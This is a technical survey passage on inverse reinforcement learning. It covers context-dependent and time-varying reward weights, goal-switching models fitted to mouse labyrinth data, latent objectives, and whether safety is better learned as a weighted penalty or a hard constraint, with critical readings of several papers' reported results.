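The inequity-averse agent helps a poorer partner and hinders a richer one, so its weight on the partner's reward changes sign with the situation. Most of the methods described so far would miss this because they assume a demonstrator's weights never change. With varying weights, an observer can explain more behaviour, but the explanation can be much harder to read.

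### A choice that no fixed weights explain

Suppose a driver can take one of three routes, each scored from 0 to 1 on speed and on safety.

| Route | Speed | Safety | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Back roads | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring road | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A driver who judges each route by its worse score takes the ring road, but a driver who puts positive weights on speed and safety never does. Tossing a coin between the motorway and the back roads gives an average of 0.5 on both speed and safety. That average beats the ring road under any positive weights, so at least one of those two routes must also beat the ring road.

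Allowing for mistakes doesn't help much. In a Boltzmann choice model with non-negative weights, the ring road's probability can't exceed one third. Suppose the driver takes it nine times in ten and splits the remaining trips evenly between the other two routes. The best fit with non-negative weights is then zero on both speed and safety, which describes someone who doesn't care about either. Allowing negative weights gives a best fit of about −28.9 on both, which reproduces the record exactly but describes someone who hates speed and safety and would almost always take a fourth route scoring 0 on each.

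A weighted sum would work perfectly if the analyst added "the worse of the two scores" as a third component. This is the old argument that any nonlinearity can go into the components, but the analyst must already suspect the rule to know which component to add.

Some evidence suggests that people's rewards combine components in ways a plain sum can't capture. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) inferred the rewards of people walking around a museum room, using their distances to the exhibits as components. The inferred reward depended partly on combinations of distances that can't be separated into one term per exhibit. For instance, being close to two exhibits might be worth more than the sum of being close to each. The method calculates reward from the distance between the current component values and a learned reference point. It measures this distance in hyperbolic space,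 which is curved and has more room at its edges than a flat plane. The method did about as well as leading methods on established benchmarks and did especially well when data were scarce. But its output is a reference point, which is harder to interpret than a list of weights.

### From fixed weights to unrestricted networks

The smallest change to a fixed-weight model is to let the weights depend on the context. For example, the household robot described earlier puts a high weight on safety when it is given an instruction about a sleeping child. Within each context, the reward is still an ordinary weighted sum.

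*Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the components to the context. A learned function takes a component, such as the angle of a cup, and the state of the surroundings, and returns a new value between 0 and 1. The same tilt might count for much more above a laptop than above a sink. The weights still set the trade-off between, say, keeping away from hot objects and being careful with liquids near electronics.

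Behaviour alone can't distinguish these two approaches. If rain raises the merging driver's risk weight from 1 to 1.5, a risk of 0.6 lowers the reward by 0.9. The reward falls by the same amount if the weight stays at 1 but rain makes the driver count that risk as 0.9. The driver might mind risk more in the rain, or might think that merging in the rain is riskier. Learning the driver's values would therefore take other evidence, such as the driver's own estimate of how likely a crash is.

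A monotone network has more freedom to combine the components in complicated ways, but improving one of them never lowers the reward. *MonoNet* (2019) argued for this restriction in classifiers. Its early layers can learn any high-level features, but in the layers after them, raising a feature must always move the output in the same direction. People find linear models easy to read largely because they can tell whether a change in one input will raise or lower the output, and a monotone network keeps that property. The rule that picks the ring road is monotone, and so is progress × (1 − risk). However, the components no longer have a fixed exchange rate. On a route scoring 0.7 for speed and 0.4 for safety, the ring-road driver would give up some speed for even a tiny gain in safety, but no safety for any amount of speed.

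The most flexible option is a neural network, which can turn the components into a reward in any way. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) introduced this in place of a weighted sum of hand-selected features. The maximum-entropy gradient is easy to extend to the network, because the chain rule passes the difference between observed and expected visits back to its parameters. However, the likelihood is no longer concave in those parameters, and there are no component weights to report.

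Researchers can try to explain a learned reward afterwards. *Infer and Adapt* (2023) used a deep network to infer a reward for two-legged walking, then approximated that reward with a second network that maps chosen features monotonically to it. These features could include quantities outside the original state, such as leg length or the force from the ground. The first network stays fully flexible, but an explanation based on the second is only as accurate as the approximation.

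Program code is another way to make a flexible rule readable. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Sapora and colleagues' language model wrote a reward out of terms that apply to numbered sensor readings. A comment in the code describes a "strong bonus" when readings 0 and 1 are negative, as the expert's typically are. But the code subtracts 2.5 points for each unit below zero and 2 for each unit above, so the reward is highest at zero and slightly lower for negative readings than for positive ones of the same size. Anyone who reads the code can catch this mistake, but someone who relied on the comment would misdescribe the goal.

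### A network that reads the road

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, use a network to set the weights for each scene. It reads the last second of the agents' motion and, if available, a map. For each agent it outputs four positive weights on costs:

- squared distance to the goal
- closeness to other agents, which grows without limit as two agents approach each other
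- squared distance beyond the edge of the lane
- control effort, meaning turning and acceleration

The weights can differ between scenes but stay fixed along each trajectory. A separate planner then uses them to compute an equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues train the network with the maximum-entropy method, but approximate the normalising sum. For each of 500 demonstrations, they generate 30 alternative trajectories from the same starting point and sum over those instead of every possible trajectory. The gradient adjusts the network's parameters, so each demonstration affects the weights the network gives in other scenes. This could help when a single scene contains too little information to determine its own weights.

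The main tests used simulated agents with known weights. In one task the agents swapped places without colliding, and in another five cars navigated a motorway on-ramp. The researchers measured the network's contribution by replacing it with direct gradient fitting of the weights and running 50 trials of each version.

| Task | Weight error, network | Weight error, direct fitting | Collisions, network | Collisions, direct fitting |
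|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents swapping | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 agents swapping | 1.18 | 3.13 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 agents swapping | 3.82 | 6.51 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 cars merging | 0.88 | 1.24 | 0 | 2 |

With two agents, direct fitting recovered the weights better than the network did, but it led to two collisions, while the network led to none. Weights can be closer to the true values overall and still put too little weight on avoiding collisions. In the other tasks, the network clearly recovered the weights better.

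It is much less clear that reading the map and the motion in this way is what helped. An earlier system, KLGame, uses a simpler network to set the weights. It also keeps one planner setting fixed, which determines how closely agents follow a reference behaviour. Liu and colleagues normally raise this setting when agents are near obstacles or each other, but they also tested their system with the setting fixed. The weight errors were then 0.19, 1.49, 4.43 and 1.03, against 0.18, 1.18, 4.15 and 0.92 for KLGame. In this fairer comparison, the more elaborate network recovered the weights slightly worse in every task. (The paper describes the change from 1.18 to 1.49 as a reduction.)

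The reported errors are also puzzling because they go up to 6.51. The paper defines the weight error as 1 minus the average cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weights. When all weights are positive, the cosine lies between 0 and 1, so the error should too. The reported figures may be sums over the agents rather than averages. The network's errors per agent would then be 0.10, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.18, and the task with 20 agents would look easier than the one with four. Errors could still be compared within a row, but not between rows.

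The training objective has a similar problem. It includes a penalty for breaking rules about collisions and lanes, but as printed, this penalty adds up the relevant components over the demonstrations and contains no weights. The demonstrations don't change during training, so the penalty is a constant and can't influence what the network learns. Yet the results changed when the researchers varied the penalty's strength in the merging task. Without the penalty, the weight error was 1.14 and there were two collisions. At the usual strength of 0.1, the error was 0.88 with no collisions, and at a strength of 10 it rose to 1.29. The gap between 1.14 and 0.88 is about five times what chance variation between trials would typically produce. Either the code calculates something different from the printed formula, or the gap comes from differences between training runs.

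Liu and colleagues also tested the system on two small robots sharing a floor with a person, after training it on people's joystick demonstrations. Planning took 35 milliseconds per step, fast enough for real-time use. But the demonstrators' true weights are unknown, and the researchers list the reliance on simulated demonstrations as a limitation.

### Mice that get thirsty and tired

The weights can also change while the demonstrator is acting. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) studied this using recordings of mice published by Rosenberg and colleagues in 2021. Two groups of ten mice spent seven hours in the dark with access to a labyrinth of 127 junctions and dead ends. One group was short of water and could drink at a port at the end of one path, while the other was not short of water and had no port.

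The method writes the reward of location s at time t as

r(s, t) = α1(t) u1(s) + α2(t) u2(s) + ...

Each u is a "goal map", which gives every location a reward, and each α is the weight on that map at time t. The maps serve as the components, but the algorithm has to learn them as well as the weights. With 127 locations and 20 time steps, a separate reward for every location at every time step would require 127 × 20 = 2,540 numbers, while two maps and their weights need only 2 × (127 + 20) = 294. The method also assumes that each weight changes in small random steps, because thirst and fatigue change slowly compared with individual decisions. It alternates between fitting the maps with the weights fixed and fitting the weights with the maps fixed.

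For the thirsty mice, the method found a water map, with a high reward at the water port, and a home map, with a high reward at the entrance. The water map's weight started high and fell while the home map's weight rose, and after about six seconds home became more rewarding than water. The other mice also had a home map, but their second map, which the researchers called "explore", spread reward over much of the maze and gave very little to the entrance. For both groups, the model predicted held-out behaviour much better than methods with a fixed reward.

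However, all the mice in a group share the same weight curves, so a smooth curve doesn't show that any single mouse changed its goal gradually. If ten mice each switched abruptly from water to home, one per second for ten seconds, the group's average preference for water would still decline smoothly. The researchers used clustering to select about 200 similar trajectories per group, partly so that the goals would change in a similar way over time.

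*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also infers reward weights that change with time. It first learns weights that describe what the animal tends to do, then subtracts the discounted value of what comes next to get the weights on immediate reward. Calculating that value is practical only with discrete states and actions, so the researchers checked the inferred rewards only in discrete experiments.

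### Goals that switch

If a mouse changes its goal suddenly, a model with a small set of distinct goals should fit better. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues assume that the animal pursues one goal at a time and that the chance of switching depends only on its current goal. Their algorithm estimates the probability of each goal at every step of every trajectory, then infers each goal's reward from the steps that probably belong to it. It repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

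On the same labyrinth data, a model with two goals best balanced fit and complexity for the thirsty mice. The researchers named the goals "thirsty" and "tired". Mice were much more likely to switch from "thirsty" to "tired" than back. Averaged over all trajectories, the probability of "thirsty" fell gradually, as expected if individual mice switched at different times.

This model predicted the mice's moves better than the one with smooth weights, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that a step describes changes of goal better than a smooth curve. That may well be right, but the models differ in other ways. The switching model gives each trajectory its own switching times, can reward particular actions as well as locations, and uses a different method to infer rewards. In a simulated grid where the agent switched goals, it beat the smooth model even when both had only a single goal, so at least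 some of its advantage there did not come from switching.

A model in which switching depends only on the current goal can't represent frustration that builds up. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) introduces PRISM, which uses a recurrent neural network to summarize the history so far and output a probability for each goal. In one test, a simulated agent became 15 percentage points more likely to switch goals each time it hit a barrier. PRISM tracked the hidden count of barrier hits and recovered the agent's policies slightly better than the earlier switching model.

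On 238 recordings from the thirsty mice, PRISM found three goals: water, home and exploration. Its score for predicting held-out moves was −0.65, against −0.73 for SWIRL, a 2025 method by Ke and colleagues. If these are average natural logarithms per move, PRISM typically gave a mouse's actual move a probability of about 52%, compared with 48% for SWIRL.

But the comparison may overstate how well PRISM predicts actions. At each step, the network reads the current location and action, then assigns the goal that helps predict that same action. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random. A model with one goal that always favours left and another that always favours right could choose the goal that matches each turn and appear to predict perfectly. If the researchers calculated the test scores with these inputs, as the paper's description suggests, the scores partly measure how well the model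 can label a move it has already been given.

This would also help explain why adding goals keeps improving the score:

| Number of goals | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse labyrinth | −0.87 | −0.76 | −0.65 | −0.59 | −0.55 | −0.52 |
| Robot arm | −2.52 | −1.81 | −1.43 | −1.17 | −0.97 | −0.82 |

The robot data came from people remotely controlling an arm. With four goals, the segments looked like approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. With five or more, the segments became too short to name, and the new goals mostly picked up small adjustments of the gripper. Sheng and colleagues therefore stopped at four, although six scored best. Zhu and colleagues also used judgement in their study of mice choosing between two water spouts. The statistics supported either two or three goals, and they chose three because it was easier to interpret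 biologically. The number of goals in these papers is partly the researchers' decision.

Some of the apparent changes of goal also have a simpler explanation. A mouse could collect water from the port at most once every 90 seconds, so even a mouse with a constant desire for water would have good reason to leave after drinking. Models that describe the mouse's situation only by its location can't represent this delay, so the goals inferred with them may show a loss of thirst when the port was just empty. Refilling the port immediately would separate the two explanations, since a mouse that had drunk enough would still leave.

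*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) offers a way to represent such cases by inferring a reward machine, which has a small memory that lets the reward depend on what has already happened. The animal's preferences can then stay fixed while the reward available to it changes.

The three labyrinth models also assume that the mouse plans as if its current goal would last forever. A mouse that was still mainly looking for water, but expected to want its nest soon, might choose a route that ended near the entrance. The models would attribute this choice to the mouse already wanting to go home.

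### Components without names

In the labyrinth, the algorithm found the maps and the researchers named them afterwards. Other methods fall between this approach and fixing the list of components in advance. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a person teaches the robot a component by demonstrating sequences of states in which that component steadily decreases, for example by moving a cup away from a laptop. A network learns to predict which of two states has more of the component. The researchers then put the learned components on a common scale so that their weights reflect relative importance. The person names each component with something specific in mind, but the network could still learn the wrong quantity if the examples don't rule it out.

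Latent objective discovery looks for components without human examples. *LOD* (Sun and Shi, 2026) developed it for training groups of agents with different rewards. It approximates each agent's reward at each moment as a weighted sum of a few hidden objectives that all the agents share, where each agent's weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The algorithm alternates between estimating the objectives and estimating the weights, much as in the labyrinth study.

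But the algorithm is given the rewards and breaks them into parts to make training easier, so it doesn't infer goals from behaviour. When the agents receive only one shared reward, the method instead uses an estimate of how much better each agent's action was than its alternatives. Making that estimate still requires knowing the shared reward. The method improved training in three of four versions of two simple cooperative tasks, and in several harder ones. Sun and Shi set the number of objectives by hand and found that the best number depends on the task.

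They describe the resulting weights as an interpretable account of what each agent prefers. Higher training scores don't show that the weights capture those preferences, because different sets of objectives can explain the same rewards. Suppose three robots weigh coverage against safety at 80/20, 50/50 and 20/80. The algorithm could instead treat the first robot's entire reward as one objective and the third robot's as the other. The weights would then be 100/0, 50/50 and 0/100, and all three rewards would fit equally well. If coverage and safety vary independently by similar amounts, the method's penalty on large objectives favours this second answer. A researcher who labelled the two objectives "coverage" and "safety" would then wrongly conclude that the first robot gives safety no weight.

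### Why linear mixing is easier to train

Some multi-agent methods instead use a mixing network to combine the agents' values into a value for the whole team. *MisoDICE* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) uses one to learn from recordings that contain both good and bad teamwork. Each agent has its own estimate of how promising its situation is, and the team's value is a weighted sum of these estimates plus a constant. These weights apply to agents' long-run values, so they don't measure how much any agent cares about a component such as safety or speed.

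Bui and colleagues' mathematics for combining agents' values is still relevant to mixing reward components. They prove that a linear mix keeps the training problem convex, so every local minimum is a global one. With a multi-layer network, the problem is no longer convex in the agents' values. They also avoid nonlinear mixing because it tends to overfit when data are limited. In 19 simulated battles, their learned weighted sum beat a plain sum 18 times and tied once.

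The guarantee holds when either the weights or the values are held fixed, but not when both change at once, because the mix multiplies one by the other. Suppose there is a single agent and the team's value should be 1. A weight of 1 and a value of 1 fit perfectly, and so do a weight of −1 and a value of −1. Halfway between them, both numbers are 0, so the team's value is 0 instead of 1. The same problem arises when an algorithm learns goal maps and their weights together, but not when the components are fixed in advance and the weights don't vary.

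### How much freedom is too much?

If the weights can take any value in every state, we learn nothing about the demonstrator by writing its reward as a weighted sum, because the sum can equal any reward R wherever at least one component is nonzero. In each such state s, we can choose a component f that isn't zero there, give it the weight R(s)/f(s), and set the other weights to zero.

The same trick works when the weights depend on the action. Suppose the merging driver enjoys waiting, with a reward of 5 for waiting and 0 for anything else. Waiting brings only 0.4 progress, so a progress weight of 12.5 when the driver waits and 0 otherwise reproduces these rewards exactly. But these weights make the driver appear to care strongly about progress while waiting, when the driver actually enjoys the waiting itself.

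*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) points out that a model that multiplies each input by a coefficient that depends on the inputs is nearly as powerful as any deep network, and no easier to interpret, if the coefficients are unrestricted. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) likewise warns that modeling each input's contribution separately doesn't guarantee meaningful explanations, because the contributions can be unstable and inconsistent without explicit constraints.

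The 2018 paper's solution is to make the coefficients vary more slowly than the inputs. A little calculus shows why this helps. If progress is p and its weight is w(p), the reward from progress is w(p) × p, and a small increase in p changes it at the rate

w(p) + p × w′(p)

where w′(p) is the rate at which the weight itself changes. The weight gives the true effect of more progress only if the second term is small. With w(p) = 2/p, the weight is always positive, but the reward is 2 however much progress the driver makes. The two terms cancel exactly.

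The methods in the earlier examples limit this freedom in different ways. Liu and colleagues hold the weights fixed along each trajectory, Ashwood and colleagues let them drift slowly, and Zhu and colleagues allow only a few distinct reward functions. But each of Zhu and colleagues' functions can assign any reward to each action in each state, so it may describe a habit as easily as a goal. One of the three "intentions" inferred in the experiment with two water spouts was to choose the opposite side from last time, whether or not the last choice had given water. The researchers called this exploration, but a mouse that just had a habit of alternating would behave the same way.

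Requiring the weights to follow a simple rule can also be useful, even if they change abruptly. The driver who takes the ring road can be described by a weighted sum that puts a weight of 1 on whichever score is worse and 0 on the other. The weight on safety jumps from 1 on the motorway to 0 on the back roads, but the rule can be stated in a sentence. Except when the two scores are equal, each weight also correctly gives the effect of a small change in its component on the sum.

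## Is safety one more weighted term, or a limit that all agents share?

In a weighted sum, enough progress can make up for any risk, but many of the rules people follow don't seem to work like that. Someone who would never drive through a red light, however late they were, has a hard constraint, meaning a state or action they rule out regardless of its reward. A strong dislike of running red lights can produce almost the same observed behaviour as a hard constraint, but the two predict different behaviour when the situation changes.

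### A price and a ban

The ten merges gave a progress weight of 6.10 and a risk weight of 7.32. If this driver now stopped going altogether, an analyst could explain the change by raising the risk weight to 20 or by adding a ban on going.

| | Go now | Merge gently | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Risk weight raised to 20 | 0.1% | 46% | 54% |
| Going banned | 0% | 75% | 25% |

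Every option carries some risk, so a higher risk weight also makes waiting more attractive relative to merging gently. The ban removes only the option of going and leaves the other two in their old ratio of 3 to 1. The analyst can tell the two explanations apart by looking at what the driver does instead of going.

This works only if the analyst already knows the progress weight. A driver with a progress weight of 13.7 and a risk weight of 30 would merge gently 75% of the time, wait 25% and go 0.03%, which looks just like a ban on going. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Methods for inferring constraints therefore usually assume a known reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behavior the reward does not.

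A penalty on going, instead of on risk in general, comes closer to a ban. With an extra penalty of 5 for going, the original driver goes only 0.2% of the time, and the probabilities of the other options stay in the same ratio to each other. But a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty. If the driver is late for a flight and the progress weight rises to 30, they go about three quarters of the time, whereas under a ban they would still never go.

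### When a limit acts like a price

Some limits apply to an average instead of a single act. The standard way to handle such a limit is to turn it into a penalty, so that the driver maximizes

average reward − λ × (average risk − limit)

where λ is a Lagrange multiplier that can't be negative. It is zero if the driver would stay below the limit anyway, and can be positive only when the limit is binding.

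Suppose a driver has a progress weight of 6.10 and doesn't mind risk at all, but has to keep average risk at or below 0.26. In the maximum-entropy model, the multiplier for this limit is 7.32, so the driver behaves exactly like the original one, who had a risk weight of 7.32 and no limit. An observer can't tell from the ten merges whether the 7.32 comes from the driver's own dislike of risk or from a limit the driver has to obey.

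The two drivers would behave differently on a quieter road. If every risk fell to a third of its old value, the driver with the limit would stay below 0.26 even if they ignored risk, so the multiplier would drop to zero and that driver would go 84% of the time. The driver who dislikes risk would go 66% of the time.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a theorem on when this conversion works. The best value under the penalty equals the best value under the limit if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly below the limit. (The second requirement is known as Slater's condition.)

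However, equal values don't guarantee equal behaviour. Suppose a perfectly consistent driver cares only about progress but has to keep average risk at or below 0.4. The best plan is to go half the time and merge gently half the time. With the right multiplier on risk, 0.75, going and merging gently are both worth 0.55. Always going is therefore as good as the mixed plan, although its risk of 0.6 breaks the limit. Boltzmann choice avoids this problem because it produces only one set of probabilities for each set of weights.

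A ban is a limit of zero on something that can't be negative, such as the number of times the driver goes. No policy can stay strictly below zero, so the theorem doesn't apply. If a driver has a short list of options and always picks the best one, a large enough penalty still deters them, but a driver who makes Boltzmann choices will sometimes go, however large the finite penalty is.

Agents that share a limit may also have different multipliers for it. The two drivers described earlier pushed at 0.8 and 0.5 where their lanes joined. If neither minds conflict and each would like to push at 1, but their pushes can't add up to more than 1.3, then this is an equilibrium, because each is already pushing as hard as the other's choice allows. The multiplier is 0.4 for driver 1 and 1.0 for driver 2. Any other split of 1.3 is also an equilibrium if neither push exceeds 1.

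Ren and Kamgarpour's method separates each agent's own cost from the effect of a known shared limit, but they consider only games in which all agents have the same multiplier. Under that assumption, these two drivers would both push at 0.65. An analyst who assumed this would have to attribute the difference between 0.8 and 0.5 to the drivers' preferences, when it might just reflect who claimed the space first.

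### Inferring a ban from what nobody does

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known reward and look for the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. With a set of constraints C, the maximum-entropy model becomes

P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z(C) if trajectory ζ obeys C, and 0 otherwise

where R(ζ) is the trajectory's total reward and Z(C) sums exp(reward) over the permitted trajectories only.

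Banning something that a demonstrator did would give the recorded trajectories zero probability, so the only candidates are states and actions that no demonstrator used. Banning one of these leaves the numerator unchanged and never increases Z(C), so it never lowers the likelihood. If the model assigned probability p to trajectories that use the banned state, the ban raises the log-likelihood of each recorded trajectory by −log(1 − p).

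For the merging driver, the original weights predict going 20% of the time. If the driver never went in ten merges, a ban on going would make the record about nine times as probable. A ban on an unused option predicted only 1% of the time would make the record just 1.1 times as probable. Evidence for a ban therefore comes mainly from attractive options that the demonstrator never took. The algorithm also needs a stopping rule, because otherwise it could keep banning everything that nobody did.

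Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, apply a similar idea to robots whose equations of motion are unknown. Their method learns a local model of the motion from safe demonstrations, then uses it to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward. If the demonstrator was behaving optimally, a constraint must have ruled these trajectories out, so the method treats them as examples of violations without any robot having to commit a real one. The method also checks the demonstrations against the conditions for a constrained optimum, including the rule that a multiplier is zero unless its limit is binding. In simulated robot tasks, it learned constraints more safely and from less data than earlier methods that also use fixed recordings.

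All these inferences depend on the assumed reward. If the analyst believes that the driver's risk weight is 7.32 when it is really 20, and the driver never goes in 50 merges, the analyst would calculate that this had about a 1 in 70,000 chance of happening without a ban. The analyst would then confidently infer a ban that doesn't exist.

### Sorting demonstrators into types

Knowing the reward in advance is even harder when the demonstrations come from people who want different things. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues sorted unlabelled trajectories into demonstrator types using expectation-maximization, a standard method that alternates between guessing the missing labels and refitting the model.

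Suppose we first guess that drivers are equally likely to be one of two types, the hurried driver from earlier (wp = 2, ws = 1) or the nervous one (wp = 1, ws = 4). Each recorded driver makes five merges. If a driver goes three times, merges gently once and waits once, that record is about 21 times as probable under the hurried weights as under the nervous ones, so the probability that this driver is hurried is 95%. For a driver who goes once, merges gently twice and waits twice, the probability is 36%.

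The algorithm then sets each type's share of the population to the drivers' average probability of belonging to it. It refits the weights by running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning once per type, counting each driver in proportion to their probability of belonging to that type. The first driver counts as 0.95 of a driver for the hurried type and 0.05 for the nervous type. The algorithm then recalculates the probabilities with the new weights and repeats both steps until little changes.

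Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested this on a small grid with puddles. Five trajectories came from a walker who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. The algorithm sorted the clear cases correctly, and after one round it gave an ambiguous route a 30% probability of coming from the walker who avoided puddles. The researchers allowed for five types, but the algorithm found only two distinct policies, and the other three were copies.

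In a second test, a person drove in a highway simulator in four styles, which differed in whether the driver avoided collisions and whether they minded leaving the road. The program then had to drive well by a new driver's standards, given a short recording of that driver. Sorting the earlier drivers into types worked better than treating them all as one driver or ignoring them. The program chose its own behaviour by averaging the types' rewards, weighted by each type's probability. Averaging is reasonable here even if no actual driver has the average weights, because the program has to serve a driver whose type is uncertain.

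The algorithm can settle on a poor answer if it starts from a poor guess, so *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) begins by grouping demonstrations with similar component totals. Someone also has to choose the number of types, unless the method can add types as needed. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) allows this with a Dirichlet process, a prior that always leaves some probability for a type not yet seen.

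These methods need more than one choice from each person. If we see only one merge from each of ten drivers, we can't tell whether the drivers are all of one inconsistent type or of three consistent types. The methods also assume that a demonstrator's goal stays the same throughout a trajectory, as Zhu and colleagues note.

### One set of bans for every type

Multi-Objective Constraint Inference, or MOCI, combines the two ideas. Shah and colleagues assume that each type has its own weights but that everyone faces the same forbidden states. The probability of a permitted trajectory is

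P(ζ) = ρ1 exp(w1·f(ζ)) / Z(C, w1) + ρ2 exp(w2·f(ζ)) / Z(C, w2) + ...

where ρ1 is the first type's share of the population, w1 its weights, and f(ζ) the trajectory's component totals. A forbidden trajectory has a probability of zero.

In each round, the algorithm runs the two steps just described and then searches for constraints. It tries banning each state that no demonstrator visited, and keeps the ban that raises the log-likelihood most. It continues until the best remaining ban would raise the log-likelihood too little.

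Observing several types of walker can help distinguish a shared ban from a preference. Walkers who like grass would avoid a patch of rock anyway, so their absence from it is weak evidence of a ban. If walkers who like rock also avoid the patch when it is on their way, a ban becomes more plausible.

The paper describes MOCI as banning a state only if this raises the likelihood for all types at once. However, the printed score is a total over all demonstrations, and banning an unvisited state can't lower the likelihood for any type, so one type's behaviour can be enough to justify a ban. Suppose the two types are equally common, and the model predicts that 20% of grass-lovers but no rock-lovers will cross a cell. If nobody crosses it, a ban raises the average log-likelihood by 0.11, which exceeds the 0.05 threshold that Shah and colleagues used in one experiment.

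They call the choice of threshold arguably the most critical step. With a single type, a threshold of 0.05 per trajectory means banning an unvisited cell if the model predicted that at least 5% of trajectories would cross it. The suggested thresholds of 0.01 to 2 correspond to between 1% and 86% of trajectories.

Averaging per trajectory lets one threshold work for datasets of different sizes, but it ignores how much evidence there is. If the model predicts that 6% of trajectories will cross a cell, a single trajectory that misses it is enough to ban the cell. At 4%, even a thousand trajectories that all miss the cell are not enough, although this would almost never happen by chance.

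On a 5-by-5 grid with water as the forbidden terrain, MOCI's mean squared error in the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a method derived from Scobee and Sastry's and 0.36 for one based on a neural network. If a method marks each cell as either allowed or banned, these errors correspond to fewer than one wrong cell out of 25 for MOCI, about six for the second method and nine for the third.

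Shah and colleagues also ran MOCI with only one type on the same kind of mixed data, and repeated each version 50 times. The F1 score in the table, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of inferred bans that were real with the share of real bans that the algorithm found.

| | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint error | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| F1 score | 0.891 | 0.907 |
| Share of permitted cells wrongly banned | 2.2% | 2.1% |
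| Log-likelihood per trajectory | −203.732 | −203.699 |

The version with one type already had an error of 0.0267, so separating types explains almost none of MOCI's large lead over the other methods. The lead may come from learning the reward, which the older methods take as given. The difference in F1 is 0.016, which is small compared with the typical variation between runs of 0.13 to 0.16.

Adding the second type consistently raised the likelihood, and Shah and colleagues report the gain as statistically significant. But over 20 trajectories the log-likelihood rose by only 0.66, which makes the data less than twice as probable. By a common rule of thumb, each added parameter should raise the log-likelihood by at least 1, and the second type adds four weights. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites an earlier method for learning constraints from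 a mixture of demonstrations, and a comparison with that method would have been more informative.

MOCI also inferred constraints that didn't exist. On a 6-by-6 grid, it banned the water cells and several dry ones, including an ordinary cell near the top right that no demonstration had visited. These false constraints were most common when there were few demonstrations, and slightly more common on larger grids.

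Water creates a further problem because it is both a forbidden terrain and a component with its own weight. Because nobody walks on water, the algorithm lowers water's weight in the first round. The model then predicts fewer visits to water, which weakens the evidence for a ban. Once the algorithm has banned every water cell, the weight no longer affects any permitted trajectory, so further fitting can't correct it. Shah and colleagues interpret the negative weights on water as aversion, but the walkers may have avoided it only because they couldn't cross it.

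### Does inferring constraints beat inferring rewards?

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) argue in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that inferring constraints often doesn't require specialised methods. The usual methods adjust three things in nested loops: a cost function c that represents the constraint, its multiplier λ, and the policy. Behaviour depends on λ and c only through their product, so a method that can scale the cost function freely can learn this product directly and drop one of the loops. The result is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known.

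Hugessen and colleagues compared the two approaches on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of certain positions. Their basic version broke the constraints less often than the standard constraint method, and an improved version also earned significantly more reward on average. But results varied a lot between runs, and the two approaches trained the robots with different algorithms, so the researchers don't conclude that the simpler approach is always better.

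Yue and colleagues replied that the simpler approach is easier to train but less safe to reuse. Their bound on the number of samples it needs is (1 − γ)² times the bound for the constraint method, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, it is a hundred times smaller. Both bounds are upper limits, so they don't prove that the constraint method needs more data.

The argument about reuse is stronger. Suppose one path earns 2 but passes through an unsafe state, while a safe path earns 1, and the demonstrator takes the safe path. A penalty of 1.1 on the unsafe state explains this choice, because it reduces the unsafe path's value to 0.9. In a new environment, the unsafe path earns 2.1 and the safe path earns 0.9. With the same penalty, the unsafe path is worth 1.0, so an agent that relies on the penalty takes it, while an agent that learned a ban on the unsafe state still avoids it.

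They found the same problem in four small grids, where they raised the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15 and made movement less predictable. The learned penalties led to unsafe behaviour, while the learned constraints kept the agent out of the forbidden cells. Multiplying the reward by up to 15 without changing the penalty is a severe test, but anyone who reuses a penalty for a more valuable task could have the same problem.

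The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because Hugessen and colleagues had already written that the learned cost can serve as a constraint in a new task if the designer fits a new multiplier. In the two-path example, forbidding every state with a penalty would solve the problem. But a fitted cost function may also put small penalties on harmless states, so someone has to decide how large a penalty must be before a state is forbidden.

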